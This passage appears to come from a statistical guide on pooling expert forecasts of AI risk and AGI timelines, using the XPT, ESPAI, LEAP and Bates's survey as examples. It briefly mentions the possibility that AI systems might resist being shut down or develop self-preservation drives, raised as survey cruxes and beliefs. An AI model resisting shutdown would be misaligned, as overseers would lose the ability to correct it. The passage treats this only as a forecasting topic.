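A confidence interval shows how precisely a sample estimates an average. For a mean, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × s/√n on either side, where s is the standard deviation of the answers and n is the number of people. The summit survey had 59 respondents, a mean of 34.1% and a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the mean runs from about 28% to 40%. The answers themselves ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half lay between 14% and 50%.

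If the organisers had surveyed 5,900 people with the same range of views, the interval would have shrunk to between 33.5% and 34.7%, but the middle half of the answers would still have run from 14% to 50%. A larger sample makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce disagreement. It doesn't correct non-response bias either, because the formula doesn't account for people who didn't respond.

Experts can disagree widely even when the confidence interval around their combined forecast is narrow. Grace and colleagues' interval for human-level AI was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. They explain in the caption that the larger sample made them surer of the average view, and that respondents' predictions had not converged. They also plot a random selection of individual forecasts, which shows how widely respondents differ.

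The XPT's medians have confidence intervals too, which its organisers calculated by repeatedly resampling the answers and taking the median each time. The AI experts' median risk estimate was 3%, with an interval of 0.49% to 10%. This interval describes the uncertainty in the median. The individual answers varied far more, with most of the 29 experts' answers spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, with an interval of 0.10% to 0.75%. The two groups' intervals overlap slightly, so the eightfold difference between their medians is itself uncertain.

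The XPT's forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100 varied widely. The median across experts and superforecasters was about 1%. The 5th percentile was roughly one in a million, and the 95th was 37%, about 390,000 times higher. These figures exclude seven people who answered exactly zero, six of them superforecasters. Among the superforecasters who gave a positive number, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest.

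Some of this range must be noise. Participants later recalled careless answers from teammates, such as giving an event a higher chance by 2030 than by 2050. And nobody has enough experience to tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk. But noise at the bottom of the scale cannot explain why some serious participants gave 0.1% and others gave 30%.

The standard deviation is a poor summary of answers like these. For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was one in a million, but the reported standard deviation was 2.6. In a discussion of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a reader objected that this seemed too high because the superforecasters' highest answer was 10%. One of the organisers replied that the figure was in percentage points and was a little misleading because the answers were so far from a bell curve. A few high answers account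 for nearly all of the standard deviation. Percentiles, such as the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th, describe such data better.

### Disagreement between experts and each expert's own doubt

People can also confuse the spread of a group's answers with the uncertainty of its members. A group could agree on 2033 as its best guess while every member thought 2060 quite possible. The middle half of the summit's attendees gave a date between 2031 and 2036 as the point by which artificial general intelligence had an even chance of arriving. That range shows how far their best guesses differed, whereas the 168-year range that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave for the arrival of superintelligence shows one person's uncertainty. A reader confused the two when he or she cited Kokotajlo's range to argue that the summit's understated the uncertainty.

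LEAP measured both kinds of variation. On questions about quantities, its experts gave a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile instead of a single number. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's three numbers, pooled the curves, and split the variance of the pooled distribution with the law of total variance:

total variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

Here wᵢ is expert i's weight, and the weights add up to 1. That expert's curve has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and μ is the weighted average of the means. The first sum is the experts' average uncertainty about their own forecasts, and the second is the disagreement between them.

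Suppose one expert expects 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another expects 30% with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average of their variances is (25 + 225)/2 = 125. Each mean is 10 points from the average of 20%, so disagreement adds 100. The total variance is 225, so the pooled forecast has a standard deviation of 15 points, and disagreement accounts for 44% of the variance.

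LEAP asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert said 18%. The pooled distribution had a standard deviation of 22 points, and its middle half ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. The experts' own uncertainty made up 53% of the variance and their disagreement 47%. These shares correspond to standard deviations of about 16 and 15 points, which do not add up to 22 because only variances add.

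Reporting only how far the experts' best guesses differed would therefore leave out more than half of the variance. For 2025, the variance was much smaller and the experts' own uncertainty made up 65% of it, so disagreement accounted for a larger share in forecasts for later dates.

Across all the LEAP questions that let experts express uncertainty as percentiles, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variance and the experts' own uncertainty for 49%. These shares depend partly on the shape of the curves fitted to the answers, because the experts gave no numbers below their 25th percentile or above their 75th. The shares also may not apply to questions about extinction, where each respondent gives a single probability.

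The same formula works for a yes-or-no question if the outcome counts as 1 or 0. A respondent's own variance is then p(1 − p), where p is the probability they gave, and the disagreement is the variance of these probabilities. For the ten invented answers, the respondents' own variances average 0.072 and the disagreement is 0.078, so disagreement makes up 52% of the total. This share depends heavily on respondent J, who gave 90%. If J had said 10% and the other nine answers had stayed the same, it would be only 22%.

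### Why discussion has not closed the gap

The XPT's groups hardly moved in four months of sharing arguments, which should have brought them closer together if they disagreed only because they knew different things. Karger and colleagues note that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically. They suggest that people may instead look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

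This fits the pattern but does not prove the explanation, because the tournament was a weak test of persuasion. One superforecaster complained that the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, leaving little time for the main disagreements about AI. Another participant recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussion.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more focused test, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10%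 to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement. Many participants who changed their forecasts gave reasons from outside the project. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs cited growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

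The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. For example, a sceptic whose estimate was 1% might give an event a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and say they would raise their estimate to 3.4% if it happened and lower it to 0.4% if it did not. One of the best cruxes was whether the evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI systems could operate autonomously and resist being shut down. The organisers calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. So people could agree about most of what would happen by 2030 and still disagree strongly about 2100.

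The two sides were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included a wider range of harms, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the original dispute was therefore about timing and whether AI would go as far as killing everyone or ending civilisation. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

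The organisers had chosen the participants because they disagreed, and staff of the project's funder helped to find the concerned ones. The results can therefore help explain why people disagree, but they don't measure how common each view is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a broader group of 111 academics, industry professionals and safety researchers, about 10% of the people invited. Their beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that humans could always switch off a misbehaving AI. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

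Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about ideas from AI safety research, and concluded that better explanations of these ideas would help. But worry could instead lead to knowledge, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The survey's figures on familiarity also conflict. According to the abstract, 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with different goals would seek similar means such as self-preservation. A table in the same paper implies that at least 37% knew a little about it.

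Field's packages show which beliefs go together, but they do not show that the respondents split into two camps. Height and weight are correlated, but people do not divide into one group that is tall and heavy and another that is short and light. An analyst has to plot the answers to find out whether there are two camps.

### When the answers form two humps

When forecasters fall into two camps, their forecasts cluster around two values, and a single summary number may describe a view that hardly anyone holds. Suppose all 22 people in the adversarial collaboration had given their side's final median, either 0.12% or 20%. The mean and the median would both be about 10%, but no participant's forecast would have been close to that.

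The median also becomes unstable. One more concerned participant would have raised it from 10% to 20%, and one more sceptic would have lowered it to 0.12%. Either addition would have moved the mean by less than half a percentage point, but doubling the number of concerned participants would have raised the mean to 13.4%. Both the median and the mean therefore depend partly on how many people of each kind the organisers invited.

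A bump in a chart of forecasts can come from a group of experts who share a view, or just from people choosing round numbers such as 5%, 10% and 50%. The scale also matters, because one in a thousand and one in a billion look the same on an ordinary chart but are far apart on a logarithmic one. The analyst should plot the answers on both scales and check whether the bumps match a known difference between the experts, such as their profession or how they came to take part.

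If the experts split into distinct groups, it is better to report each group's median and size than a single figure for everyone. The summit's organisers published the whole distribution, in which the largest cluster lay between 20% and 29% and a second one began at 50%. The mean of 34% falls between the two. Someone who still needs one number has to decide how much weight each group deserves, which can't be determined from its size alone.

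## Choose a rule for combining single probabilities

An analyst who has comparable answers from a known group of people still has to combine them into one number. Four pooling rules are common. In the table, p₁ to pₙ are the n probabilities, and o₁ to oₙ are the same probabilities written as odds.

| Rule | Calculation | Ten-respondent example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n | 18.4% |
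| Trimmed mean | Drop the k lowest and k highest answers, then take the mean of the rest | 11.7% (k = 1) |
| Geometric mean of odds | O = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), then O/(1 + O) | 5.8% |
| Median | Sort the answers and take the middle one, or the midpoint of the middle two | 5% |

The easiest way to get the geometric mean of odds is to average the log-odds and convert the result back to odds. The ten log-odds add up to −27.96, so their average is −2.80. That corresponds to odds of e^(−2.80), or 0.061, and to a probability of 0.061/1.061, or 5.8%.

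Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities is a common mistake. For the ten answers, it gives a 4.3% chance of extinction and a 70.7% chance of no extinction, which add up to only 75%. Dividing each by their total makes them add up to 100% and raises the chance of extinction to 5.8%, the same result as the geometric mean of odds.

### Which answers move the result

The rules differ because they respond to different extreme answers. The table shows what happens when one respondent in the example changes their mind.

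| Change | Mean | Trimmed mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 11.7% | 5.8% | 5% |
| A goes from 0.1% to 0.0001% | 18.4% | 11.7% | 3.0% | 5% |
| J goes from 90% to 10% | 10.4% | 6.7% | 3.8% | 5% |
| J goes from 90% to 99.9999% | 19.4% | 11.7% | 16.3% | 5% |

When most answers are low, the arithmetic mean depends mainly on the few high ones. J's answer alone contributes 9 of the mean's 18.4 percentage points, so the mean can't fall below 9% whatever the other nine people answer. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to answers close to 0% or 100%, so A's move to one in a million nearly halves it, and J's move to near-certainty almost triples it. The median depends only on the middle two answers, which none of these changes affects.

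The trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median, and its result depends on how many answers the analyst drops. Dropping one answer from each end gives 11.7%, dropping two gives 7.2%, dropping three gives 5.5%, and dropping four leaves the median of 5%. Anyone who reports a trimmed mean should therefore choose how many to drop before seeing the answers.

The choice of rule can change a decision. Suppose a town could spend £10 million on a barrier that would prevent £500 million of flood damage, and two engineers put the chance of a flood at 10% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, which makes the expected damage about £25 million, so the barrier is worth building. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.04%, which makes the expected damage about £5 million, so the barrier is not worth building. If the second engineer had said one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would still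 be about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds would give about 1 in 95,000. Under that rule, one person who gives a low enough probability can make almost any precaution look not worth its cost.

Whether that is a fault depends on why the engineer is so confident. If she has inspected the river and found that it no longer reaches the town, her answer should have much more influence than the arithmetic mean allows. If she ran a simple model and reported its output, the chance that the model is wrong is far greater than one in a billion. Adamczewski finds the behaviour of the geometric mean of odds appealing in theory, but advises using it only when extreme predictions can be taken at face value.

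### Answers of exactly 0% or 100%

An answer of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the product of the odds zero, so the geometric mean of odds gives 0% whatever everyone else answered. Similarly, one answer of 100% makes the result 100%. If a survey contains both, the formula is undefined.

Such answers are common in AI surveys. The XPT, for example, had seven zeros for extinction caused by AI. In ESPAI's questions about dates, Adamczewski found that for nearly every year, many of the curves fitted to respondents' answers were indistinguishable from 0 or 1, which made the geometric mean of odds unusable without adjustment.

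The usual adjustment is winsorizing, which replaces answers beyond a chosen cap with the cap itself. With a cap of 1% and 99%, for example, an answer of 0% or 0.2% becomes 1%. The result then depends heavily on the cap. Suppose respondent A had written 0%:

| Cap | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 18.9% |
| 1% and 99% | 7.6% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 5.8% |
| 0.01% and 99.99% | 4.6% |
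| One in a million from either end | 3.0% |
| One in a billion from either end | 1.5% |

Once the cap is low enough to affect only the zeros, making it ten times smaller multiplies the pooled odds by 10^(−z), where z is the share of respondents who answered zero. Each tenfold reduction therefore cuts the pooled odds by about a fifth if one answer in ten is zero, and by about half if three in ten are.

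Adamczewski tried several caps on the ESPAI data and concluded that the choice of cap is too subjective, and affects the results too much, for a headline figure. The experiment also showed how little extreme answers affect the arithmetic mean, which roughly matched the geometric mean of odds when answers below 10% were raised to 10% and answers above 90% were lowered to 90%. Similarly, for the ten invented answers, the geometric mean of odds with that cap is 18.9% and the arithmetic mean is 18.4%. The cap is severe for a survey in which respondents estimated when events would become 10% and 90% likely.

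Another option is to set the cap by rank. Replacing the lowest of the ten answers with the second lowest, and the highest with the second highest, gives 5.4% whether A wrote 0.1% or 0%. This avoids picking a number for the cap, but it fails if two or more of the ten people answer zero. It would be better to ask anyone who enters 0% whether they mean less than 1 in 1,000, less than 1 in a million, or truly impossible.

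### What each rule guarantees

Another way to choose is to list the properties that a good rule should have and work out which rules have them. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), survey the results. Several of the properties sound too obvious to mention:

- If everyone gives an event the same probability, the pooled probability should be that number.
- The pooled probability of an event should depend only on the probabilities people gave to that event.
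- No single person should always determine the result.
- It should make no difference whether people take in new evidence before or after the analyst pools their answers. The technical name for this is external Bayesianity.

The arithmetic mean has the first three properties but lacks the fourth. Suppose two experts give an event probabilities of 2% and 50%, and then both learn of evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by four, raising their probabilities to 7.5% and 80%.

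| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 58.4% | 43.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 36.4% | 36.4% |

The geometric mean of odds gives the same answer either way, because multiplying every expert's odds by four also multiplies their geometric mean by four. So does the median for a yes-or-no question with an odd number of experts, because the multiplication leaves the experts in the same order. Both results assume the experts agree on how strong the evidence is.

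Elkin and Pettigrew explain why no rule has all four properties once a question has three or more possible outcomes. Mathematicians proved in the early 1980s that only arithmetic means, with equal or unequal weights, have the first two properties. A 1964 theorem shows that such a mean can guarantee the fourth only if one person has all the weight, which breaks the third.

The geometric rule lacks the first two properties. In an example from the same book, two forecasters both give a 50% chance of no rain. One splits the rest into 1/6 for heavy rain and 1/3 for light rain, and the other reverses those two probabilities. Pooling the three outcomes geometrically gives no rain a probability of about 51.5%, although both said 50%. Pooling only "rain" and "no rain" gives 50%.

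This matters for ESPAI's question that asks respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. An analyst who pools the answers geometrically has to say whether they used all five outcomes or only "extremely bad" against everything else. Medians have a different problem, because they may not add up to 100%. If three people each put 80% on a different one of three outcomes and 10% on each of the others, the median for every outcome is 10%, and the medians add up to 30%.

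Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that external Bayesianity is worth having. If one expert thought the new evidence likely and the other thought it unlikely, its arrival is a reason to trust the first expert more, which equal weights ignore. In the example above, suppose the evidence had an 80% chance of appearing if the event was coming and a 20% chance if it was not. The expert who said 50% would have expected the evidence with probability 0.5, and the expert who said 2% with probability 0.212. Setting the new weights in proportion to these numbers gives the first expert 70% of the weight. The weighted mean of 80% and 7.5% is then 58.4%, the same result as pooling before updating.

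The arithmetic mean handles new evidence correctly if the analyst adjusts the weights each time. Survey organisers rarely do this and instead give everyone equal weight in every round. The geometric mean of odds is more consistent when the weights stay equal.

A more serious fault, according to the book, is that the arithmetic mean can link events that every forecaster thinks are independent. Suppose two people each think that two events are independent, and one gives each event a 10% chance while the other gives each 90%. The average probability of each event is 50%, so the chance of both would be 25% if the events were independent in the pooled forecast. But the two people put the chance of both at 1% and 81%, which average 41%, so the pooled forecast treats the events as strongly linked. Geometric pooling does not always preserve independence either.

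### Tests on questions with known outcomes

No rule has every desirable property, so it makes sense to test which one predicts best. The tests below use the Brier score and the log score, and lower is better for both. The log score is −ln(q), where q is the forecast probability of what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% gets a log score of 4.6 and a forecast of 0.01% gets 9.2, while their Brier scores are almost the same.

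Compared with copying the forecast of one expert picked at random, the arithmetic mean gives the largest guaranteed improvement in expected Brier score, and the geometric mean of odds gives the largest guaranteed improvement in expected log score. If two experts forecast 10% and 50%, the arithmetic mean is 30%, which improves the expected Brier score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens. The geometric mean of odds gives 25%, which improves the expected log score by 0.11 either way. This suggests using the geometric mean of odds when the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters, but it does not show which rule will score better on real questions.

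*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) compared the rules on 899 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting platform Metaculus. One version of the comparison weighted all forecasters equally, and the other gave more weight to recent forecasts.

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights | Brier, recent weighted more | Log, recent weighted more |
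|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.410 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.418 | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.439 | 0.122 | 0.392 |

The geometric mean of odds came first on both scores and with both sets of weights, but the differences between the rules were small. All three rules did far better than answering 36% every time, the share of questions that resolved as "yes", which would have given a Brier score of 0.230. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily helped more than changing the rule. It improved the Brier score of the geometric mean of odds by 0.014, while switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean improved the score by 0.008.

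Two older tests gave compatible results. Satopää and colleagues (2014) pooled the forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds again beat the arithmetic mean and the median. Seaver (1978) had 11 groups of four people answer 100 trivia questions and found little difference between the two means. The probabilities only ran from 5% to 95%, a range in which the rules rarely disagree by much.

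The geometric rule usually gives more extreme results than the arithmetic mean, which is a good reason to doubt that it won by combining information better. If a crowd's pooled forecasts are too cautious, any rule that makes them more extreme will score better. Sevilla also tested extremized versions of both means, choosing each extremizing factor after the outcomes were known. With recent forecasts weighted more, most of the original gap disappeared. The geometric version had a Brier score of 0.111 and a log score of 0.350, compared with 0.112 and 0.355 for the arithmetic version.

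It is also risky to apply these results to forecasts of extinction. Metaculus did not accept forecasts below 1% or above 99% at the time, so the test never included an answer of 0.1% or zero. On everyday questions the two rules nearly agree. For forecasts of 20% and 60%, the arithmetic mean gives 40% and the geometric mean of odds gives 38%. For 0.1% and 60%, they give 30% and 3.7%, and there is very little evidence about which is better. Metaculus users also see how their past forecasts turned out, while most AI researchers who answer a survey have never had a 1% forecast checked. The researchers' extreme answers are probably noisier, and noise hurts the geometric mean of odds most.

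### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

Alex Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is the best-known case of the pooling rule changing a headline estimate of AI risk. It put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, later named Bates a winner of its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest.

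The essay uses a model adapted from a 2021 report by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith. Catastrophe requires six steps, and each step's probability assumes that the earlier ones have happened. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk and pooled their answers to each step with the geometric mean of odds:

| Step | Pooled answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use such AI | 97.2% |
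| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI gains access to inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives 18.7%. The respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, and their pooled answer was 23.2%. The two figures are close, so the survey results did not suggest a risk below 2%.

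The 1.6% came from a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and roughly 5% were 50% or more. Low products are common because one low answer is enough to make the whole product small, and high answers to the other steps cannot make up for it. For example, five answers of 60% multiply to 7.8%. A sixth answer of 10% lowers the product to 0.8%, but even a sixth answer of 100% would not raise it.

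Bates combined the 5,000 products using the geometric mean of odds and got 1.6%. Their arithmetic mean was about 9.7%. Bates describes the products as worlds we might be living in, and concludes that we are more likely than not to be in one where the risk is below 3%.

If the products really are possible worlds, the overall risk has to be their arithmetic mean. This follows from the law of total probability:

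P(catastrophe) = Σ P(world) × P(catastrophe in that world)

Suppose, for example, that a coin toss decides which of two boxes you draw a ball from. One box has 1 red ball in 100 and the other has 50. The chance of drawing red is the arithmetic mean, 25.5%, so if you repeated the toss and the draw a thousand times, you would get about 255 red balls. The geometric mean of odds gives 9.1%, and someone who accepted bets on red at those odds would lose a lot of money. If the first box had no red balls, the geometric mean of odds would give 0%, even though about a quarter of the draws would still be red.

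Bates's own results rule out 1.6% in the same way. If there is a 5% chance of living in a world where the risk is at least 50%, the overall risk must be at least 5% × 50% = 2.5%.

Bates did not want readers to put too much emphasis on the 1.6% and argued that the distribution matters more than any average. This is a fair point if people can find out whether they are in a low-risk or a high-risk world before they act, because the two call for different plans. But someone who has to decide now whether to pay for a precaution needs to know the overall chance that it will be needed, which is the arithmetic mean.

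### Mixing answers from different people

The simulation has a second problem, which affects both means. It combines one person's answer to the first step with another person's answer to the second, which treats the steps as unrelated. Someone who is pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about others. Suppose one respondent gives 50% to all six steps and another gives 90% to all six. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives 1.6% and 53.1%, with an arithmetic mean of 27.4%. Random mixtures of their answers have an arithmetic mean of 11.8%.

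The same thing happened with the real answers. All of the following figures come from the same 42 people:

| Calculation | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each person's own six answers, then pool the totals | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Multiply random mixtures of answers, then pool the products | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers nearly halved the arithmetic mean. Changing the pooling rule had a larger effect, moving the result by a factor of six or more in both rows. The geometric mean of odds does not always give a low number, since it also produced the 23.2% when people estimated the total risk directly. It gave a low number here because multiplying six answers creates some extremely small totals, and the geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to those.

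Many respondents may not have believed the overall probabilities their answers implied. A person who thinks the overall risk is 20% can easily give six answers that multiply to 2%, especially if they don't fully assume at each step that the earlier steps have happened. An analyst should show respondents the product of their answers and let them revise it before pooling.

Exact zeros also had an effect. Bates changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, so an answer of 99.9% counted as more certain than one of 100%. Removing the most extreme tenth of the answers to each step raised the result from 1.6% to about 7%.

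### Rival models and different people's opinions

The argument from the boxes shows how to handle one's own uncertainty. An analyst who has three models of AI risk, believes exactly one is right, and gives each a one-third chance should take the arithmetic mean of their results. The same applies to experts if the analyst thinks one of them is right but has no idea which.

People's considered opinions are usually pieces of evidence about the same event, and several of them can be partly right at once. A forecaster who says 5% may already have allowed for several models, including some that other forecasters prefer. The law of total probability still holds, but it does not give the probability of the event when one person has said 5% and another 20%. That probability depends on what each of them knows and how reliable they are.

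A card example from the philosopher Toby Ord shows that no formula can always find the right combined probability from the individual probabilities alone. A dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, one card each, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says that the third player has a 50% chance of winning. Every mean or median of their answers is 50%. But a player holding the king would have said 0%, so the third player must have it and is certain to win.

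Respondents to surveys such as ESPAI know different things and answer with varying care. For these surveys, the tests on resolved questions give a modest reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds to the arithmetic mean, while the zeros and the noise at the bottom of the scale are a reason to prefer the median. The geometric mean of odds and the median often agree, because if the answers are spread fairly evenly on the log-odds scale, the middle answer is close to the average log-odds. In the ten-respondent example they give 5% and 5.8%. When they are far apart, the cause is usually a few answers near 0% or 100%, which the analyst should examine before choosing between the two.

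## Combine forecasts of dates

A forecast of when something will happen is a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. The curve can't fall, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. A headline date such as 2047 is usually the year in which the pooled curve reaches 50%.

Each ESPAI respondent gave three points on a curve rather than the whole curve, in either the fixed-probabilities or the fixed-years format. An analyst could report the raw answers for each format separately but could not combine them, because one group gave years and the other gave probabilities. Raw answers from different rounds also refer to different dates, since "within 20 years" meant 2036 in the 2016 survey and 2043 in the 2023 survey. Fitting a full curve to each person's answers solves both problems, but it requires assumptions about what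 people believe between and beyond their three points.

### Fitting a curve to three points

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's points. Its curve is

F(t) = 1/(Γ(k)θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

where t is the number of years since the survey, k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes it level off at 100%. A computer adjusts k and θ until the curve passes as close as possible to the three points.

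A gamma curve often fits a forecaster's answers well. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the median answers in the fixed-probabilities format were 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 gives probabilities of 10.2%, 50% and 88.4% for those intervals, close to the intended 10%, 50% and 90%. But a curve with two adjustable numbers can match only two points exactly. Suppose someone answers 10, 20 and 150 years because they expect the event fairly soon but think it could prove very hard. The gamma curve that matches their first two answers reaches 90% after 35 years instead of 150.

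When no curve fits all three points, the result depends on how the analyst measures the error. Grace and colleagues minimised the sum of the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. Adamczewski found that the worst fits under this measure matched two points well and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. For example, one respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, or odds of 9 to 1, but the fitted curve implied odds of about 7,000 to 1.

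Squared error treats that miss as no worse than fitting 60% where someone had said 50%, since both are off by about 10 percentage points. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead:

−Σ [p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

Here p is the stated probability and q is the fitted one. Compared with a perfect fit, the miss at 90% adds about 27 times as much to the log loss as the miss at 50%. Adamczewski also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly, because there was no strong reason to prefer the gamma distribution.

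None of this made much difference to the pooled forecast, even though squared error had produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. Adamczewski notes that most of the fits were acceptable, but does not fully understand why the difference was so small. The arithmetic mean is also not very sensitive to this kind of error. If 15% of respondents are moved from a probability of 90% to almost 100%, the mean rises by less than 1.5 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds is far more sensitive. If the odds of 15% of respondents were 777 times too high, as in the case above, the pooled odds would be 2.7 times too high.

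LEAP panelists' percentiles raise a similar problem. Murphy and colleagues fit a gamma curve to them, or a beta curve if the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit. They warn that the results may be less reliable in the tails, where the curve is an extrapolation. A pooled 5th or 95th percentile from such data therefore depends heavily on which type of curve the analyst chose.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

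Once every respondent has a curve, the curves can be pooled vertically or horizontally. Vertical pooling combines the probabilities that respondents give for a particular year. Horizontal pooling combines the years in which their curves reach a particular probability.

Suppose Ana's and Ben's probabilities both rise evenly from zero in 2030, with Ana's reaching 100% in 2050 and Ben's in 2110. In 2046 Ana is at 80% and Ben is at 20%, so the vertical mean reaches 50% that year. But Ana reaches 50% in 2040 and Ben reaches it in 2070, so the horizontal mean puts the 50% date in 2055.

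| Probability | Ana | Ben | Vertical mean | Horizontal mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2034 | 2046 | 2036 | 2040 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2070 | 2046 | 2055 |
| 80% | 2046 | 2094 | 2078 | 2070 |

The two pooled curves have the same average date, 2055, but the horizontal one is narrower. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that this is always true. For example, if one person is sure of 2035 and another is sure of 2095, the vertical mean gives each of those years a 50% chance, while the horizontal mean puts all the probability on 2065, a year that both of them ruled out. The horizontal curve is narrower because horizontal averaging removes the disagreement between people, which vertical averaging keeps as part of the pooled uncertainty.

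The narrower curve can still be the better forecast. The same paper tested both methods on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation, and the horizontal mean did better. Unlike those forecasts, however, forecasts of AI milestones have to allow for the possibility that the event never happens.

Grace and colleagues converted answers such as "never" and "infinity" to 100,000,000 years. For a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), the median answer in the fixed-probabilities format was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. Fewer than one "never" in a hundred answers is enough to produce a mean that large. With the vertical mean, a person who says "never" contributes a probability of about zero for every year of interest, so it does not matter which huge number replaces the word.

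The geometric mean of years reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. If 5% of people wrote "never", coding that answer as a trillion years instead of 100 million would raise the pooled number of years by 58%. The result would depend on the number the analyst chose for "never", much as the geometric mean of odds depends on the choice of cap.

### Why the median works in both directions

The median avoids these difficulties because it depends only on the order of the answers. It also gives the same curve whether we take the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. Suppose a third forecaster, Cal, has a probability that rises evenly from zero in 2030 to 100% in 2070. The three forecasters' probabilities by 2050 are then 100%, 50% and 25%, with a median of 50%. Their probabilities reach 50% in 2040, 2050 and 2070, with a median of 2050.

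This holds for any odd number of people whose curves rise without gaps or flat stretches. The median probability for a year is at least 50% exactly when more than half the group gives at least 50% for that year. The median 50% date is no later than that year under the same condition. The same argument works for any other level, such as 20% or 80%. Adamczewski thought this was probably a theorem but had not found a proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* had already proved the equivalence under certain conditions. The equivalence can fail for an even number of people if the analyst averages the middle two answers. Ana and Ben alone are an example, because the median of two numbers is their mean.

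An analyst who wants only the median 50% date can therefore take the median of everyone's 50% dates without using the curves. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* does this with forecasts from the previous year's survey and gets 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task.

A serious drawback of the median is that it can make a divided group look confident. If 99 people are each certain of a different year, from 2031 to 2129, the vertical mean rises by about one percentage point a year for a century. The median stays at 0% until 2080 and then jumps to 100%, although only one person expected the event that year.

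*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* also finds that the median is better calibrated than the mean of probabilities when the experts are independent and individually well calibrated. This favours the median, but the result is hard to apply to AI forecasts because AI researchers read the same papers and watch the same systems improve, and nobody knows how well calibrated they are about events decades away.

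### The 2023 survey reanalysed

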